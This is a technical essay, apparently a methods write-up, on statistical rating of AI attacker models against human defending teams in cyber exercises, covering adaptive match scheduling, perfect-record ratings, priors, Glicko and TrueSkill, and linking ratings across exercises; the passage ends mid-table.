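Across 39 models and ten games, the scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, a saving of 61.7%. Pairs within 40 points used 96% of their allowance, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. In two team games, a counting error made the scheduler's estimates seem more certain than they were, but the total saving would have been at least 53.3% even if those games had saved nothing. The savings did little harm to accuracy in the one test on a complete set of real games, a chess tournament between 18 models.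 The scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and put 1.10% of the pairs in the wrong order. An even schedule with the same number of games put 2.08% in the wrong order.

This approach transfers poorly to human teams, mainly because it needs many matches. In simulations, the scheduler beat an even schedule only after about 15% of the allowance had been used, which is six games per pair when the allowance is 40. Many pairings in a live exercise will never play six times. In the worked example, q for B's lead over A is 0.69. At the same win rates, each of the four pairings would need about 45 matches instead of four for q to reach 0.95.

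Pairings are also harder to adjust during an exercise, because a match on a range may last six hours and all the teams play at the same time. An exercise with three slots has only two chances to change the plan, whereas a computer can start a game at any moment, run many at once and use the results a few minutes later. Cancelling a match also leaves a human team that came for training with nothing to do, while on Game Arena it saves money.

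The stopping rule would also need to change. The scheduler tests whether one member of a pair is stronger than the other. For an attacker and a defending team, this only shows whether the attacker would win more than half of their matches. An organiser who wants to rank attackers needs the confidence that one attacker is stronger than another, although attackers never play each other, and then has to find the match between an attacker and a team that would raise that confidence most.

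Choosing matches based on earlier results also complicates the statistics. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* points out that the usual error formulas assume a schedule that doesn't depend on those results. Adaptive pairing can also make ratings drift over time. One compromise is to fix most of the schedule in advance and keep the last slot free. The organiser can use that slot to replace void matches and then to shorten the longest chains in the graph, without looking at who is winning. In the worked example, the best use of four spare matches would be B against W or A against S, which are equally good.

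## Rating participants who have played only a few matches

An attacker that wins every match has no finite best-fitting rating, because a higher rating always makes its record more likely. Suppose it wins three out of three against a team of average strength, on a range where average opponents are evenly matched, so that μ and d are both zero. The probability of that record is p³, where p = 1 / (1 + e^−a). A rating of +200 Elo points makes the record 44% likely, +400 makes it 75% likely and +1000 makes it 99% likely.

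Perfect records are common when schedules are short. An attacker that wins 80% of its matches in the long run will win its first three about half the time and its first five about a third of the time. The organiser therefore needs a way to identify which ratings the results can't determine, and a defensible way to assign them.

### Finding the infinite ratings

Butler and Whelan start from Ford's 1957 proof that all the ratings are finite if, for every way of dividing the participants into two groups, each group has won at least one match against the other. An unbeaten attacker breaks this condition, as does a team that never won, because either one can be a group by itself. Two groups that never played each other also break it.

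Butler and Whelan identify the affected comparisons by drawing an arrow from participant i to participant j if i has beaten j at least once, then looking for routes along the arrows. If routes lead both from i to j and back, the results give finite odds for that pair. If routes lead only from i to j, the fitted probability that i beats j is 100%. If no route leads either way, the results are consistent with any probability.

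An invented exercise with three attackers and two teams contains all three cases:

| Pairing | Attacker wins | Team wins |
|---|---|---|
| A v East | 2 | 1 |
| B v East | 1 | 2 |
| C v East | 3 | 0 |
| B v West | 0 | 3 |

A and East have beaten each other, and so have B and East, so arrows run in both directions between A and East and between B and East. An arrow leads from C to East, but none leads back to C. An arrow leads from West to B, and none leads to West.

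| Comparison | Routes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and East with one another | Both ways | Estimable; A is 241 points above B |
| C with A, B or East | Only from C | One-sided; C is infinitely far ahead |
| West with A, B or East | Only from West | One-sided; West is infinitely far ahead |
| C with West | None | Undetermined |

The organiser would probably most like a forecast for C against West, an unbeaten attacker against an unbeaten team, but that is the one pairing for which the fit can't provide one. The fit gives the results of the six matches involving C or West a probability of 100%, so those matches don't help to estimate A's and B's ratings, which come from the other six.

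To rank participants, Butler and Whelan fall back on the round-robin winning percentage, counting every undetermined pairing as 50%. C then scores 75%, A 33% and B 17%. The 50% is only a convention, and it pulls participants with many undetermined pairings towards the middle.

The check applies directly to two pools on one range, because attackers and teams are separate items. It is not enough when several ranges share ratings but each has its own μ, because results on one range then restrict what is possible on another. In that case, the organiser can use the general test for logistic regression, which solves a linear program.

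Looking for perfect records by eye can miss infinite rating gaps. In an exercise adapted from one of Butler and Whelan's examples, Attacker 1 and Team 1 split two matches, Attacker 2 and Team 2 split two, and Attacker 1 beats Team 2 once. Everyone has won and lost at least once, but the fit still puts Attacker 1 infinitely far above Attacker 2, because Attacker 1 won the only match between the two pairs.

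Software often prints a rating even when the estimate does not exist. Butler and Whelan note that when a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist. A huge standard error is another sign. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* fits a model to fights between lizards and reports a rating of 36.7 log-odds for lizard 96, with a standard error of 38.75 million.

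Published cyber results can have the same problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that AI defenders cut an attacker's capture rate from 100% to 0% on two networks, although the rate started at 100% only on the smaller one, which had six machines. The attacker captured nothing once the defence covered every machine, so the defence's rating relative to an undefended range is infinite. It would still be infinite if each flag counted as a match. The flags were not independent anyway, because keys stolen from a web server on the smaller network opened all four databases.

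### What three wins are worth

Every finite rating for an unbeaten attacker depends on an assumption that the results did not supply. Here is what several methods make of the attacker that won three out of three against an average team, and of the same attacker if it then loses a fourth match:

| Method | Rating after 3–0 | Implied chance of beating an average team | Rating after 3–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
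| Maximum likelihood | Infinite | 100% | +191 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 5 | +544 | 96% | +181 |
| Dummy opponent, a quarter-win and a quarter-loss | +446 | 93% | +166 |
| ε-adjustment, ε = 0.3 | +382 | 90% | +158 |
| Firth's correction | +338 | 88% | +147 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | +306 | 85% | +145 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | +153 | 71% | +88 |
| Running Elo, K = 32 | +46 | 57% | +28 |

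The ordinary fit used so far is called maximum likelihood. For a participant with three wins and no losses, the slope of the log-likelihood is 3(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a win. The slope is positive at every finite rating, so the search keeps raising the rating and never stops.

A normal prior adds a belief, held before play, that ratings follow a bell curve around the pool average with standard deviation σ. The best rating now maximises

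3 ln p − a²/(2σ²)

and the slope is zero where

3(1 − p) = a/σ²

The left side is the number of wins beyond what the rating predicts, and the right side is the pull back towards the average. With σ = 2, both sides equal 0.44 when a is 1.76 log-odds, or 306 Elo points. With σ = 1, a is 0.88, or 153 points, and with σ = 5 it is 3.13, or 544 points.

Firth's correction, from 1993, was designed to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe it as adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the matches determine the ratings. With one unknown rating and three matches, the information is 3p(1 − p). The quantity to maximise is then

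p³ × √(p(1 − p)) = p^3.5 × (1 − p)^0.5

as if the attacker had won 3.5 matches and lost 0.5. The odds are 7 to 1, and ln 7 is 338 points. The same correction is a Bayesian prior in disguise. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, lists it for two teams as the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that is meant to favour no particular answer.

Hamilton and Tawn compare Firth's correction with other penalties used in assessing school work, where judges decide which of two scripts is better. The ε-adjustment, which they call the predominant method there, takes 0.3 of a win from a perfect record and counts it as a loss, at the usual software's default setting. Three wins from three become 2.7 wins and 0.3 losses, or odds of 9 to 1. Another method gives everyone the same small number of imaginary wins and losses against a dummy opponent of average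 strength. With a quarter of each, the same record becomes 3.25 wins and 0.25 losses, or odds of 13 to 1. Early rankings of American college hockey teams used half of each, which in this example would give the same result as Firth's correction.

The running Elo figure comes from three updates with the team's rating held fixed. The attacker gains 16 points for the first win, when the two sides are rated equal, then 15.3 and 14.6 for the next two, when it is already a slight favourite. A normal prior would give the same +46 if its standard deviation were only 0.45, or 78 points. An organiser who starts everyone level and uses K = 32 is therefore treating the attackers as nearly equal, probably without intending to.

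If the attacker loses the fourth match, the difference between its ratings under the three normal priors falls from 391 points to 93. An unbeaten attacker's published rating therefore depends mainly on the method, but after even one defeat it depends much more on the results. If the organiser can add a match for an unbeaten attacker, the best opponent is a stronger team.

### Which average to shrink towards

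All the methods that give finite ratings use shrinkage, which pulls a participant's rating towards a central value when they have played few matches. With two pools, that value should be the average of the participant's own pool, and μ should be left out of the penalty. If the range is so easy that the average attacker wins 90% of its matches, three straight wins are unremarkable. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1 centred on the attackers' average, an attacker that has won all three of its matches is rated only 42 points above that average.

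Firth's correction has a different centre, a 50% chance for each side. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the correction keeps estimates finite in a broad class of models and shrinks them towards equal probabilities. On the easy range, suppose every other attacker has won 27 of 30 matches against the one defending team. The correction gives them odds of 27.5 to 3.5 and the unbeaten newcomer odds of 3.5 to 0.5, which puts the newcomer 20 points below the rest. Caution about a newcomer is reasonable, but this correction pulls the rating towards an even match, and no attacker in the pool has a record close to even. I would therefore keep Firth's correction for ranges where the two sides are roughly balanced, or use it as a comparison.

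### How wide the prior should be

Attackers and defenders need separate spreads, because the spreads determine how far each side's rating moves after a surprising result. Suppose the attackers are all versions of one model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the defending teams range from students to professionals, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If an unknown attacker beats an unknown team 3–0, the attacker gains 25 points and the team loses 225, because each rating moves in proportion to its own variance. Equal spreads with the same total variance would move each rating by 125 points. Software that applies one penalty to every coefficient implicitly assumes equal spreads.

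The organiser can estimate the spread from the results. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* treats the lizards' abilities as normally distributed and estimates their standard deviation, which is 1.1 among lizards of equal size. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) uses the data to tune a similar penalty for Thurstone's version of the model. Neither approach works well with only a handful of entrants. Even if the organiser knew five attackers' true strengths, the standard deviation calculated from them would have a standard error of about 35%.

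It then helps to look at the win probabilities that a prior implies before any match. If attackers have standard deviation σₐ and teams σ_d, the log-odds for a random pairing have variance σₐ² + σ_d² around μ. With μ at zero and the same spread in both pools:

| Prior standard deviation | Pairings where the favourite wins over 90% | Pairings where it wins over 99% | Rating after 3–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
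| 1 (174 points) | 12% | 0.1% | +153 |
| 2 (347 points) | 44% | 10% | +306 |
| 4.6 (800 points) | 74% | 48% | +522 |
| 7.1 (1228 points) | 83% | 65% | +640 |

Somebody who has run exercises can judge these figures more easily than a standard deviation. With the last two priors, the winner would be nearly certain in about half or more of all pairings, and few organisers would stage such an exercise. A value between 1 and 2 looks more sensible for entrants who have passed a selection process. Hamilton and Tawn use 2 in their simulations, following an earlier finding about school assessments, but nobody has published a figure for AI attackers or the teams that face them.

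The two widest priors come from real leaderboards. *ArtifactArena* gives each robot's rating a normal prior with a standard deviation of 800 points, and Kargi and Salinas subtract a penalty of 0.01 × a² from the log-likelihood. A penalty of λa² is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 1/(2λ), so this penalty's equivalent prior has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1.

Both choices are harmless in their original studies. In *ArtifactArena*'s final round, each pair of robots from different models played 22 matches, and the prior appears to serve to fix the average rating at 1000. Kargi and Salinas had about 900 appearances per chatbot. If a chatbot won three-quarters of 900 comparisons against average opponents, their penalty would move its rating by less than a tenth of a point. In an exercise with three matches per attacker, the same penalty produces a rating of +640, which implies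 a 98% chance of beating an average team.

### Sharing information between related attackers

Two versions of the same model, or one model with two toolkits, probably have similar strengths. The organiser can build this in by writing an attacker's rating as a family part plus a version part:

a = f + v

Each part has its own normal prior. If the family part has standard deviation 0.8 and the version part 0.6, a single attacker has a standard deviation of 1, as before, but two versions in one family have a correlation of 0.64. If many matches have put one version at +200 points, a new version in the same family starts at +128 instead of zero, and its own matches then adjust its rating. Measured properties can also help set a new attacker's starting rating. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* predicts a lizard's ability from its size and adds a random part for whatever size doesn't explain. An organiser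 could use an attacker's compute budget in the same way.

This improves forecasts but makes the fairness of the competition questionable. Whelan says a prior for rating sports teams should treat all teams alike, because building in information that favours some of them would be "unfair". The prior should also treat wins and losses symmetrically, have a finite total probability, and give the same answers about the remaining teams if one is left out. Independent normal priors with a common spread meet all four requirements, as do the imaginary wins and losses against an average opponent. In a two-pool exercise, the requirement to treat all participants alike applies within each pool.

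Family information fails the first requirement, because a weak older version would lower the rating of a new one that had not yet played. The organiser can use the shared prior to plan matches and forecast results, and the equal prior for any ranking that carries a prize. A flat prior, which treats all ratings as equally plausible, does not avoid this choice. Whelan points out that the most probable ratings under it are the maximum-likelihood ones, and that its posterior is usable only when Ford's condition holds.

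How well a penalty works also depends on how matches are scheduled. Hamilton and Tawn simulated 100 items over 20 rounds, first with random pairings and then with a Swiss system, which pairs items that have similar records so far. All four penalties they tested reduced the bias substantially under random pairing, but only one did under the Swiss system, a penalty based on each item's average chance of beating the others. A bootstrap correction removed most of the bias under both schedules. Live exercises are much smaller, but an organiser who matches winners with winners can't assume that a standard penalty will correct the ratings.

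### Intervals that are not symmetrical

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes a likelihood that is roughly bell-shaped around its peak, and three wins don't produce that shape. Firth's correction gives the unbeaten attacker +338 with a standard error of 303 points, so the interval runs from −256 to +932. The results give no reason for that upper limit, because three wins are more likely at a rating of +1500 than at +338. In the more extreme case of Lizard 96, the software's test of whether the rating differs from zero gives a p-value of 1.0, even though the rating is as high as the software could push it.

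Simple bootstraps fail in the opposite direction. If an attacker has won all three of its matches, resampling those matches always gives three wins, so the refitted rating never changes and the standard error is zero. If the organiser instead resamples all the matches of a 40-match exercise, about 4% of the resamples leave out all three of the attacker's matches, and others disconnect the match graph.

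A bootstrap can also miss errors unrelated to the number of matches. *ArtifactArena* calls its bootstrap intervals a lower bound on the uncertainty because they leave out part of the process that selected the robots. Kargi and Salinas similarly point out that when language models judge chatbots, a judge's bias towards some models is the same in every resample, so resampling never reveals it. In an exercise, resampling would also fail to reveal the effect of a team being short of staff all day.

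A profile-likelihood interval follows the actual shape of the likelihood. For each candidate rating, the software refits all the other ratings and keeps the candidate if the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum. For three wins out of three, this gives an interval from +19 points to infinity. The infinite upper limit is correct, but the lower limit depends on the 1.92 cut-off, which is a large-sample approximation. The interval excludes an attacker with a 50% chance of winning each match, even though such an attacker would win all three one time in eight. An exact calculation for a single pairing puts the lower limit at a 29% chance of winning, or −154 points.

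Posterior intervals come from combining the prior with the likelihood and finding the range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. They are finite at both ends and need no large-sample approximation:

| Prior standard deviation | 95% posterior interval | Probability that the attacker is above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −106 to +440 | 88% |
| 2 | −54 to +855 | 95% |
| 5 | +58 to about +2030 | 99% |

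The prior almost entirely determines the upper limits, since three wins can't rule out any high rating. The lower limits depend more on the results and are the more useful part of the table. An organiser who publishes such an interval should also state the prior and give the interval for at least one other prior spread.

### Who is probably ahead

Most readers of a rating list want to know whether one attacker is better than another. Bayesian software can estimate the probability of this by drawing thousands of complete sets of ratings from the posterior distribution. The estimated probability that C outranks A is the share of draws in which C has the higher rating. Because each draw contains everyone's rating, the calculation allows for errors that two attackers share through a common opponent.

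Suppose three attackers have met the same average team, whose rating is known. The first has won 3 of 3, the second 9 of 12 and the third 3 of 6. With a prior standard deviation of 2, their chances of holding each rank are:

| Record | Rating | First | Second | Third | Ranks covering at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | +306 | 72% | 21% | 7% | 1 to 3 |
| 9–3 | +172 | 24% | 63% | 13% | 1 to 3 |
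| 3–3 | 0 | 3% | 16% | 80% | 2 to 3 |

The unbeaten attacker leads the attacker with nine wins by 134 points, whereas maximum likelihood would make the lead infinite. The probability that the unbeaten attacker is better is only 74%. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the lead shrinks to 18 points and the probability to 54%.

The last column is the most compact way to publish this. Readers can see from it that the results don't yet show which of the first two attackers is better, and that the third is unlikely to be the best. If the order of two attackers changes between two reasonable priors, the organiser can leave them unranked, as with attackers whose order depends on how timeouts are scored.

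## Carrying ratings from one exercise to the next

A rating based on three or four matches is very uncertain, and the easiest way to improve it is to use results from earlier exercises. The organiser can carry each participant's Elo rating into the next exercise and keep adjusting it after every match. Alternatively, the organiser can keep the match records and refit one model to all of them whenever new results come in.

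### Updating or refitting

A running rating depends on the order of the results. Suppose an attacker and a team both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins one match against the other. If the attacker wins first, it rises to 1516 and the team falls to 1484. The attacker is now a slight favourite, so it loses 17.5 points when the team wins the second match, and ends at about 1498.5. If the attacker loses first and then wins, it ends at about 1501.5. A refit gives the two sides equal ratings in both cases.

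Longer runs make the difference larger. An attacker that wins five times and then loses five times, all against teams held at 1500, ends at 1485, while one that loses five times and then wins five times ends at 1515. The extra weight on recent results is useful if the attacker's skill is changing. If its software is frozen, the 30-point difference comes only from the chance order of its results.

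Updating once at the end of each exercise removes part of the problem. The organiser calculates the rating changes for every match from the ratings before the exercise, then adds them up, so the pair with one win each would both stay at 1500. *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems* (Pelanek, 2016) reports that the original Elo system updated ratings once per tournament. Glickman's system for correspondence chess also processes each period's games together.

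A running rating can't use later evidence about past opponents. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives the example of two newcomers who play many games against each other and none against anyone else. When one of them later plays established players and its rating changes, the other's should change too, but Elo leaves it unchanged. Similarly, if a team does about as well as a new attacker in a spring exercise, and that attacker loses to everyone in autumn, the spring result was less impressive than it looked. Refitting the ratings to all the results lowers the team's rating to reflect this.

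Coulom's program fitted 10.8 million games in about seven minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, and an exercise may have only 80. The main argument for running ratings, that they need little computation, therefore matters less here than on a website with millions of games. I would use Elo updates for a live scoreboard, where spectators want to see the numbers move, and a refit for any rating the organiser publishes afterwards.

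### Choosing the K-factor

An organiser who does keep running ratings has to choose K. A small K makes ratings respond slowly to real changes, and a large one makes them jump about with every result. For a participant who always meets equal opponents with correct ratings, a standard approximation gives these figures:

| K | Matches needed to close half of a real change | Typical random error in a settled rating |
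|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 37 points |
| 32 | 15 | 53 points |
| 64 | 7 | 76 points |
| 128 | 3 | 111 points |

No value of K suits a live exercise well. If a team has improved since last year and plays five matches at K = 32, its rating will reflect only about a fifth of the improvement by the end. At K = 128 it will reflect nearly two-thirds, but the rating's random error will be twice as large.

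A common compromise is to start with a large K and reduce it as results accumulate. Pelanek describes a formula from a system for practising geography, K = 1 / (1 + 0.05n), where n is the number of answers. On the Elo scale, K starts at 174 points and falls to 116 after 10 answers and 87 after 20. A falling K suits a frozen attacker, because its old results remain as relevant as its new ones. A human team's K should eventually stop falling, or new results will barely change the rating even if the team has improved. For the same reason, attackers and teams can have different K-factors, as pupils and questions often do in educational software.

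### Points that move between the pools

When both sides have the same K, every point one side gains comes from the other. Suppose a new attacker enters at 1500 and beats five 1500-rated teams once each. With K at 32, it gains 16.0, 15.3, 14.6, 13.9 and 13.3 points, or 73 in all. Because the attacker's starting rating was too low, the teams lose the same 73 points, about 15 each, although their skill has not changed.

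The loss becomes a problem when newcomers keep arriving. If a different attacker does the same in each of four exercises and then leaves, the five teams end up at about 1445. The gaps between them hardly change, so their ranking is still sound. But a veteran attacker rated 1500, who is still an even match for them, is now forecast to win 58% of the time. An equally strong sixth team that missed all four exercises is still at 1500, so it is rated 55 points above the other five.

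A refit is much less vulnerable if the teams have earlier matches against other attackers. Those matches keep the teams' ratings stable, so the refit can account for the newcomer's five wins by giving it a high rating. With running ratings, the organiser can get a similar effect by updating only the newcomer's rating until it has played a set number of matches.

### Two-pool Elo in learning software

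The closest evidence on two-pool Elo comes from software that rates pupils against questions. A pupil who answers correctly beats the question and takes points from it, and pupils never play each other. *Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) simulated 1,000 pupils and 200 questions. Each pupil answered 1,000 times, and true abilities stayed constant. Question ratings were either fixed at their true values or updated after every answer, and questions were chosen either at random or to suit the pupil's current rating. Each of the four combinations was run 500 times, with a basic K of 0.3 log-odds, or 52 Elo points.

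In three of the four cases, the ratings settled around slightly wrong values. With random questions, ratings were too high for strong pupils and too low for weak ones. When both sides' ratings were updating, the bias averaged 11 points, which is small compared with the random fluctuation in each rating (a standard deviation of about 71 points). A larger K increased both the bias and the fluctuation. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) finds that long-run average ratings differ from true skill even with only two players, so the bias isn't specific to having two pools.

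In the fourth combination, where both sides' ratings were updating and the software chose questions by current rating, the ratings never settled. High ratings kept rising and low ones kept falling. Bolsinova and colleagues trace this to errors in the ratings. A strong pupil gets questions with high ratings, some of which are high by luck. The pupil answers these overrated questions correctly more often than the formula predicts, and gains points. Difficult questions also tend to go to overrated pupils and gain points from them. The two effects reinforce each other. When the researchers chose questions by true strength instead, the ratings did not spread apart.

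Their remedy is to keep two ratings for every pupil and every question. Odd-numbered answers update the first rating and even-numbered answers the second. The software uses only the second rating to choose questions that will update the first, and vice versa, so the luck in a rating no longer affects the pairings used to update it. The ratings then settled, with an average bias of about 13 points. But each rating uses only half of the answers, and the average pupil needed 512 pairs of answers for both ratings to settle. With a single rating and random questions, about a fifth as many steps were enough.

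A human team that plays five matches has too few to split between two ratings, and far too few for the spreading to become serious. Bolsinova and colleagues estimated that the spread of ability ratings in a large real system grew by only about 3% over four years. This was less than in their simulation, which they suggest may be because the real system used a K that shrinks for the questions. Fixing the schedule before play is a simpler way to avoid the problem than keeping two ratings. An organiser who wants to pair opponents by rating could instead hold one pool's ratings fixed, which stopped the spreading in the simulation even when the software chose questions adaptively.

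Holding one pool's ratings fixed also helps when the other pool learns. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened in Math Garden, a Dutch program for practising arithmetic. One author works one day a week for the company that develops the program. As pupils improved, they took rating points from the questions. Over two years, the average question rating in one game fell from 5 to −4 on the program's own scale, although the questions had not become easier. One pupil's rating fell along with the question ratings, so the pupil seemed to be getting worse.

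The developers kept the average question rating fixed by changing question ratings only in pairs. When a pupil answers one question correctly and the next incorrectly in the same session, or the reverse, the rating of the correctly answered question falls and the other's rises by the same amount. Only about 35% of answers now change a question's rating, but that is enough with a million answers a day. For smaller systems, the researchers suggest holding each unmatched change in a queue until an opposite one arrives.

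Frozen AI attackers correspond to the questions, and human teams to the pupils. If running ratings let the teams take 100 points from every attacker over several exercises, a team that stayed away will return with its old rating and face underrated attackers. The forecast will give an equally strong attacker a 36% chance of beating that team. With so few attackers, the organiser doesn't need a queue. After each exercise, the organiser can subtract the average change in the frozen attackers' ratings from every rating in both pools. This leaves all the forecasts unchanged, and the teams' improvement appears in their own ratings.

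### Who changes between exercises

A frozen AI attacker can serve as an anchor, a participant whose strength the organiser treats as constant to compare exercises. This works only while the model and its tools remain available. A company may withdraw a hosted model, but the organiser can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights. A new version counts as a new attacker, and its rating starts with the same wide uncertainty as any newcomer's.

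Human teams learn, tire and replace members, so a team's rating from last year is weaker evidence of its current strength than this year's matches.

The more teams' ratings typically change between exercises, the less weight last year's results should get. Suppose a team played five even matches in each of two years against opponents of known strength. A rating estimated from either year alone would have a standard error of 155 points. If the team had not changed, both years should get equal weight. If teams' ratings typically change by 100 points between exercises, last year's results should get 41% of the weight, and if they change by 300 points, only 17%.

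To measure learning during an exercise, the organiser can add a term to the model:

log-odds of an attacker win = μ + a − d − g × n

Here n is the number of matches the team has already played and g is the average improvement per match. Fatigue works in the opposite direction, so g measures the net effect. The attackers need to be frozen, and the schedule has to rotate their order.

Any estimate of g will be rough. If ten teams each play eight matches at about even odds, the standard error of g is 17 points per match, or 119 points from the first match to the eighth. An improvement of 120 points, enough to halve the attackers' odds, could easily be due to chance. For a single team, the standard error over the day is about 375 points, which is too large to estimate each team's learning rate separately.

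### Glicko, TrueSkill and whole-history rating

Several rating systems build in assumptions about change. They differ in what they keep on file and in how they treat a break:

| System | Assumption about change | A team that misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Elo with a fixed K | None stated; recent results count more | Returns with the same rating and the same K |
| Glicko | Strength drifts at random as time passes | Returns with the same rating and more uncertainty |
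| TrueSkill, as Coulom tested it | Strength drifts at random with each game | Returns with the same rating and the same uncertainty |
| Whole-history rating | Strength drifts at random as time passes | Returns with more uncertainty; new results also revise its old ratings |
| Refit without change | Strength is constant | Returns with the same rating; old and new results count equally |

Glicko, which Glickman developed from Elo's system, stores a second number for each player, the rating deviation (RD), which is the standard error of the rating. Elo's system treats all ratings as equally precise, which *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* calls its fundamental weakness. In Glicko, the larger a player's RD, the more their rating changes after each result. If a new attacker with an RD of 350 beats five teams rated 1500 with an RD of 50, the attacker's rating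 rises by 293 points and each team's falls by only 5, which greatly reduces the transfer between pools.

The RD grows again as time passes. *glicko boost*, the description of a later version, gives the original rule:

new RD = √(RD² + c²)

The result can't exceed 350. The constant c sets how much strength typically changes in one rating period, such as a month. Coulom found that a variance of 20 points² a day worked best for players of the board game Go. At that rate, a team that finished last year's exercise with an RD of 100 would return a year later with an RD of 132.

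Microsoft Research's TrueSkill makes similar assumptions. Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* that both systems assume that skill and its drift between time steps are normally distributed. TrueSkill can also rate the members of a team by treating the team's strength as the sum of their skills. This could help with defending teams that change their rosters, but the method can separate two people's skills only if they have not always played together, and most exercise teams would mix their members too little for that.

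Whole-history rating keeps every match and estimates each player's rating on every date they played. It assumes the change in a rating between two dates follows a normal distribution with variance w² × (number of days). Coulom's best value of w², 14 squared points a day, means a typical change of 20 points in a month and 71 in a year. Setting w to zero makes a rating constant, so an organiser can use zero for frozen attackers and a positive value for human teams.

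Coulom compared the systems by how often they picked the winner in 2.3 million games on a Go server. Whole-history rating was right in 55.79% of games, compared with 55.67% for a refit that assumes constant strength, 55.54% for TrueSkill, 55.52% for Glicko and 55.12% for Elo. The percentages are all low because the server pairs players of similar strength, but differences above 0.09 percentage points are unlikely to be chance. Using the complete record mattered more than allowing for drift in these games, since the constant-strength refit beat Glicko and TrueSkill even though many of the players were beginners who improved rapidly. An exercise with 80 matches is too small to detect such differences, so the organiser has to choose the system whose assumptions best fit the participants.

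All three systems assume that a player is as likely to get worse as to get better and that changes tend to be gradual, which fits human teams badly. A team that trains for a year will probably improve, and a team that loses its three best members gets worse immediately. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, notes that models with a fixed rate of change do not account for sudden shifts, and lets the rate vary. Estimating that rate takes a long record, so for teams that play once a year, it is simpler to enter a team as a new participant whenever the organiser knows that much of its roster has changed.

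### Linking two exercises

Participants who played in both exercises can connect the two rating scales. For attackers, the procedure is:

1. Before the second exercise, choose at least two frozen attackers from the first as anchors. Schedule each against as many teams as possible.
2. Enter every human team in the second exercise as a new participant, even if its name is the same.
3. Fit each exercise separately and compare the gaps between the anchors. If a gap has changed by more than about two standard errors, look for a cause, such as a missing tool.
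4. Refit all the matches together. Each anchor has one rating throughout, everyone else has a rating for their own exercise, and each combination of range and rules has its own μ.
5. Publish standard errors for comparisons between exercises, including an allowance for changes in the anchors.

With invented numbers, suppose attacker O played only in the first exercise and attacker N only in the second:

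| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −20 | −110 |
| Anchor 2 | +40 | −30 |
| Average of the anchors | +10 | −70 |
| Attacker O | +120 | – |
| Attacker N | – | +60 |

The published ratings put O 60 points ahead. But O was 110 points above the anchors and N was 130 above them, so the linked scale puts N ahead by 20. The second exercise simply had a stronger field. (The joint refit may give a slightly different figure, because it gives more weight to the better-measured anchor.)

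The error has three parts:

variance of the gap = V₁ + V₂ + τ²/m

V₁ is the error variance of O's lead over the anchors' average in the first exercise, and V₂ is the same for N in the second. The last part allows for real changes in the m anchors, where τ is the typical change in each. Even frozen software can become effectively weaker if teams have studied its methods, or if the new range runs software without the flaws it knows how to use. Suppose O and N each play ten matches, all attackers in an exercise meet the same teams equally often, and the odds are about even:

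| Anchors | Matches per anchor in each exercise | Standard error, anchors unchanged | Standard error, anchors change by about 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 220 points | 241 points |
| Two | 10 | 190 points | 203 points |
| Four | 10 | 174 points | 181 points |
| Two | 40 | 165 points | 179 points |

If O and N had played in the same exercise, the error would have been 155 points, so with two anchors and ten matches each, linking the exercises increases the error by about a quarter. A 20-point lead is far too small to be meaningful in either case. The last column also assumes that the anchors change independently. If the teams have learned to spot all of them, the anchors all become weaker together, and adding more doesn't help. A similar problem occurred in Math Garden when pupils discovered tricks that solved only certain questions, and the ratings of those questions drifted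 away from the rest. An organiser can guard against this by choosing anchors built on different models and tools, and by not publishing how they work.

Anchors should also meet similar kinds of teams in both exercises. *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and colleagues, 2025) proves that Elo ratings depend on who plays whom when results contain rock–paper–scissors patterns. An anchor that does well against students and badly against professionals would shift the whole scale if the second exercise had more professionals.

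Errors accumulate when each exercise shares anchors only with the one before. If one pair of anchors links the first exercise to the second and a different pair links the second to the third, the standard error of the rating difference between an attacker in the first and one in the third rises from 190 to 220 points, even if no anchor changes. Keeping the same anchors in all three avoids the extra step. Hofman and colleagues suggest something similar for learning software in which questions are added and removed. They propose choosing a core set of questions, holding its total rating constant and interpreting all other ratings relative to it.

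Comparing teams across exercises takes one more measurement, because a new range also changes μ. The anchors' runs on each undefended range can provide this measurement. Suppose an anchor's odds of winning on the first range are 4 to 1 when nobody defends it and 1 to 1 against Team X. On the second range, they are 2 to 1 undefended and 1 to 2 against Team Y. Y looks 120 points stronger than X if we use only the defended matches, but each team cut the anchor's odds by a factor of four. This comparison assumes that an equally skilled team would cut the odds by the same factor on either range, which is most plausible when the two networks are similar in size and type.

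## Checking a set of ratings before relying on it

The two-pool model assumes that the gap between any two attackers is the same against every defending team. If one attacker has twice another's odds of beating North, it must also have twice the other's odds of beating South. Comparisons through a shared opponent, a reference attacker or an earlier exercise all depend on this assumption. Rating software doesn't check it and will print ratings for any connected set of results.

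The assumption fails when an attacker's methods suit some teams better than others, which statisticians call an interaction. An attacker that relies on stolen passwords may beat a team that watches its servers but not its user accounts, and lose to a team with the opposite habits. Suppose that two attackers play 12 matches against each of two teams:

| | Against East | Against West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
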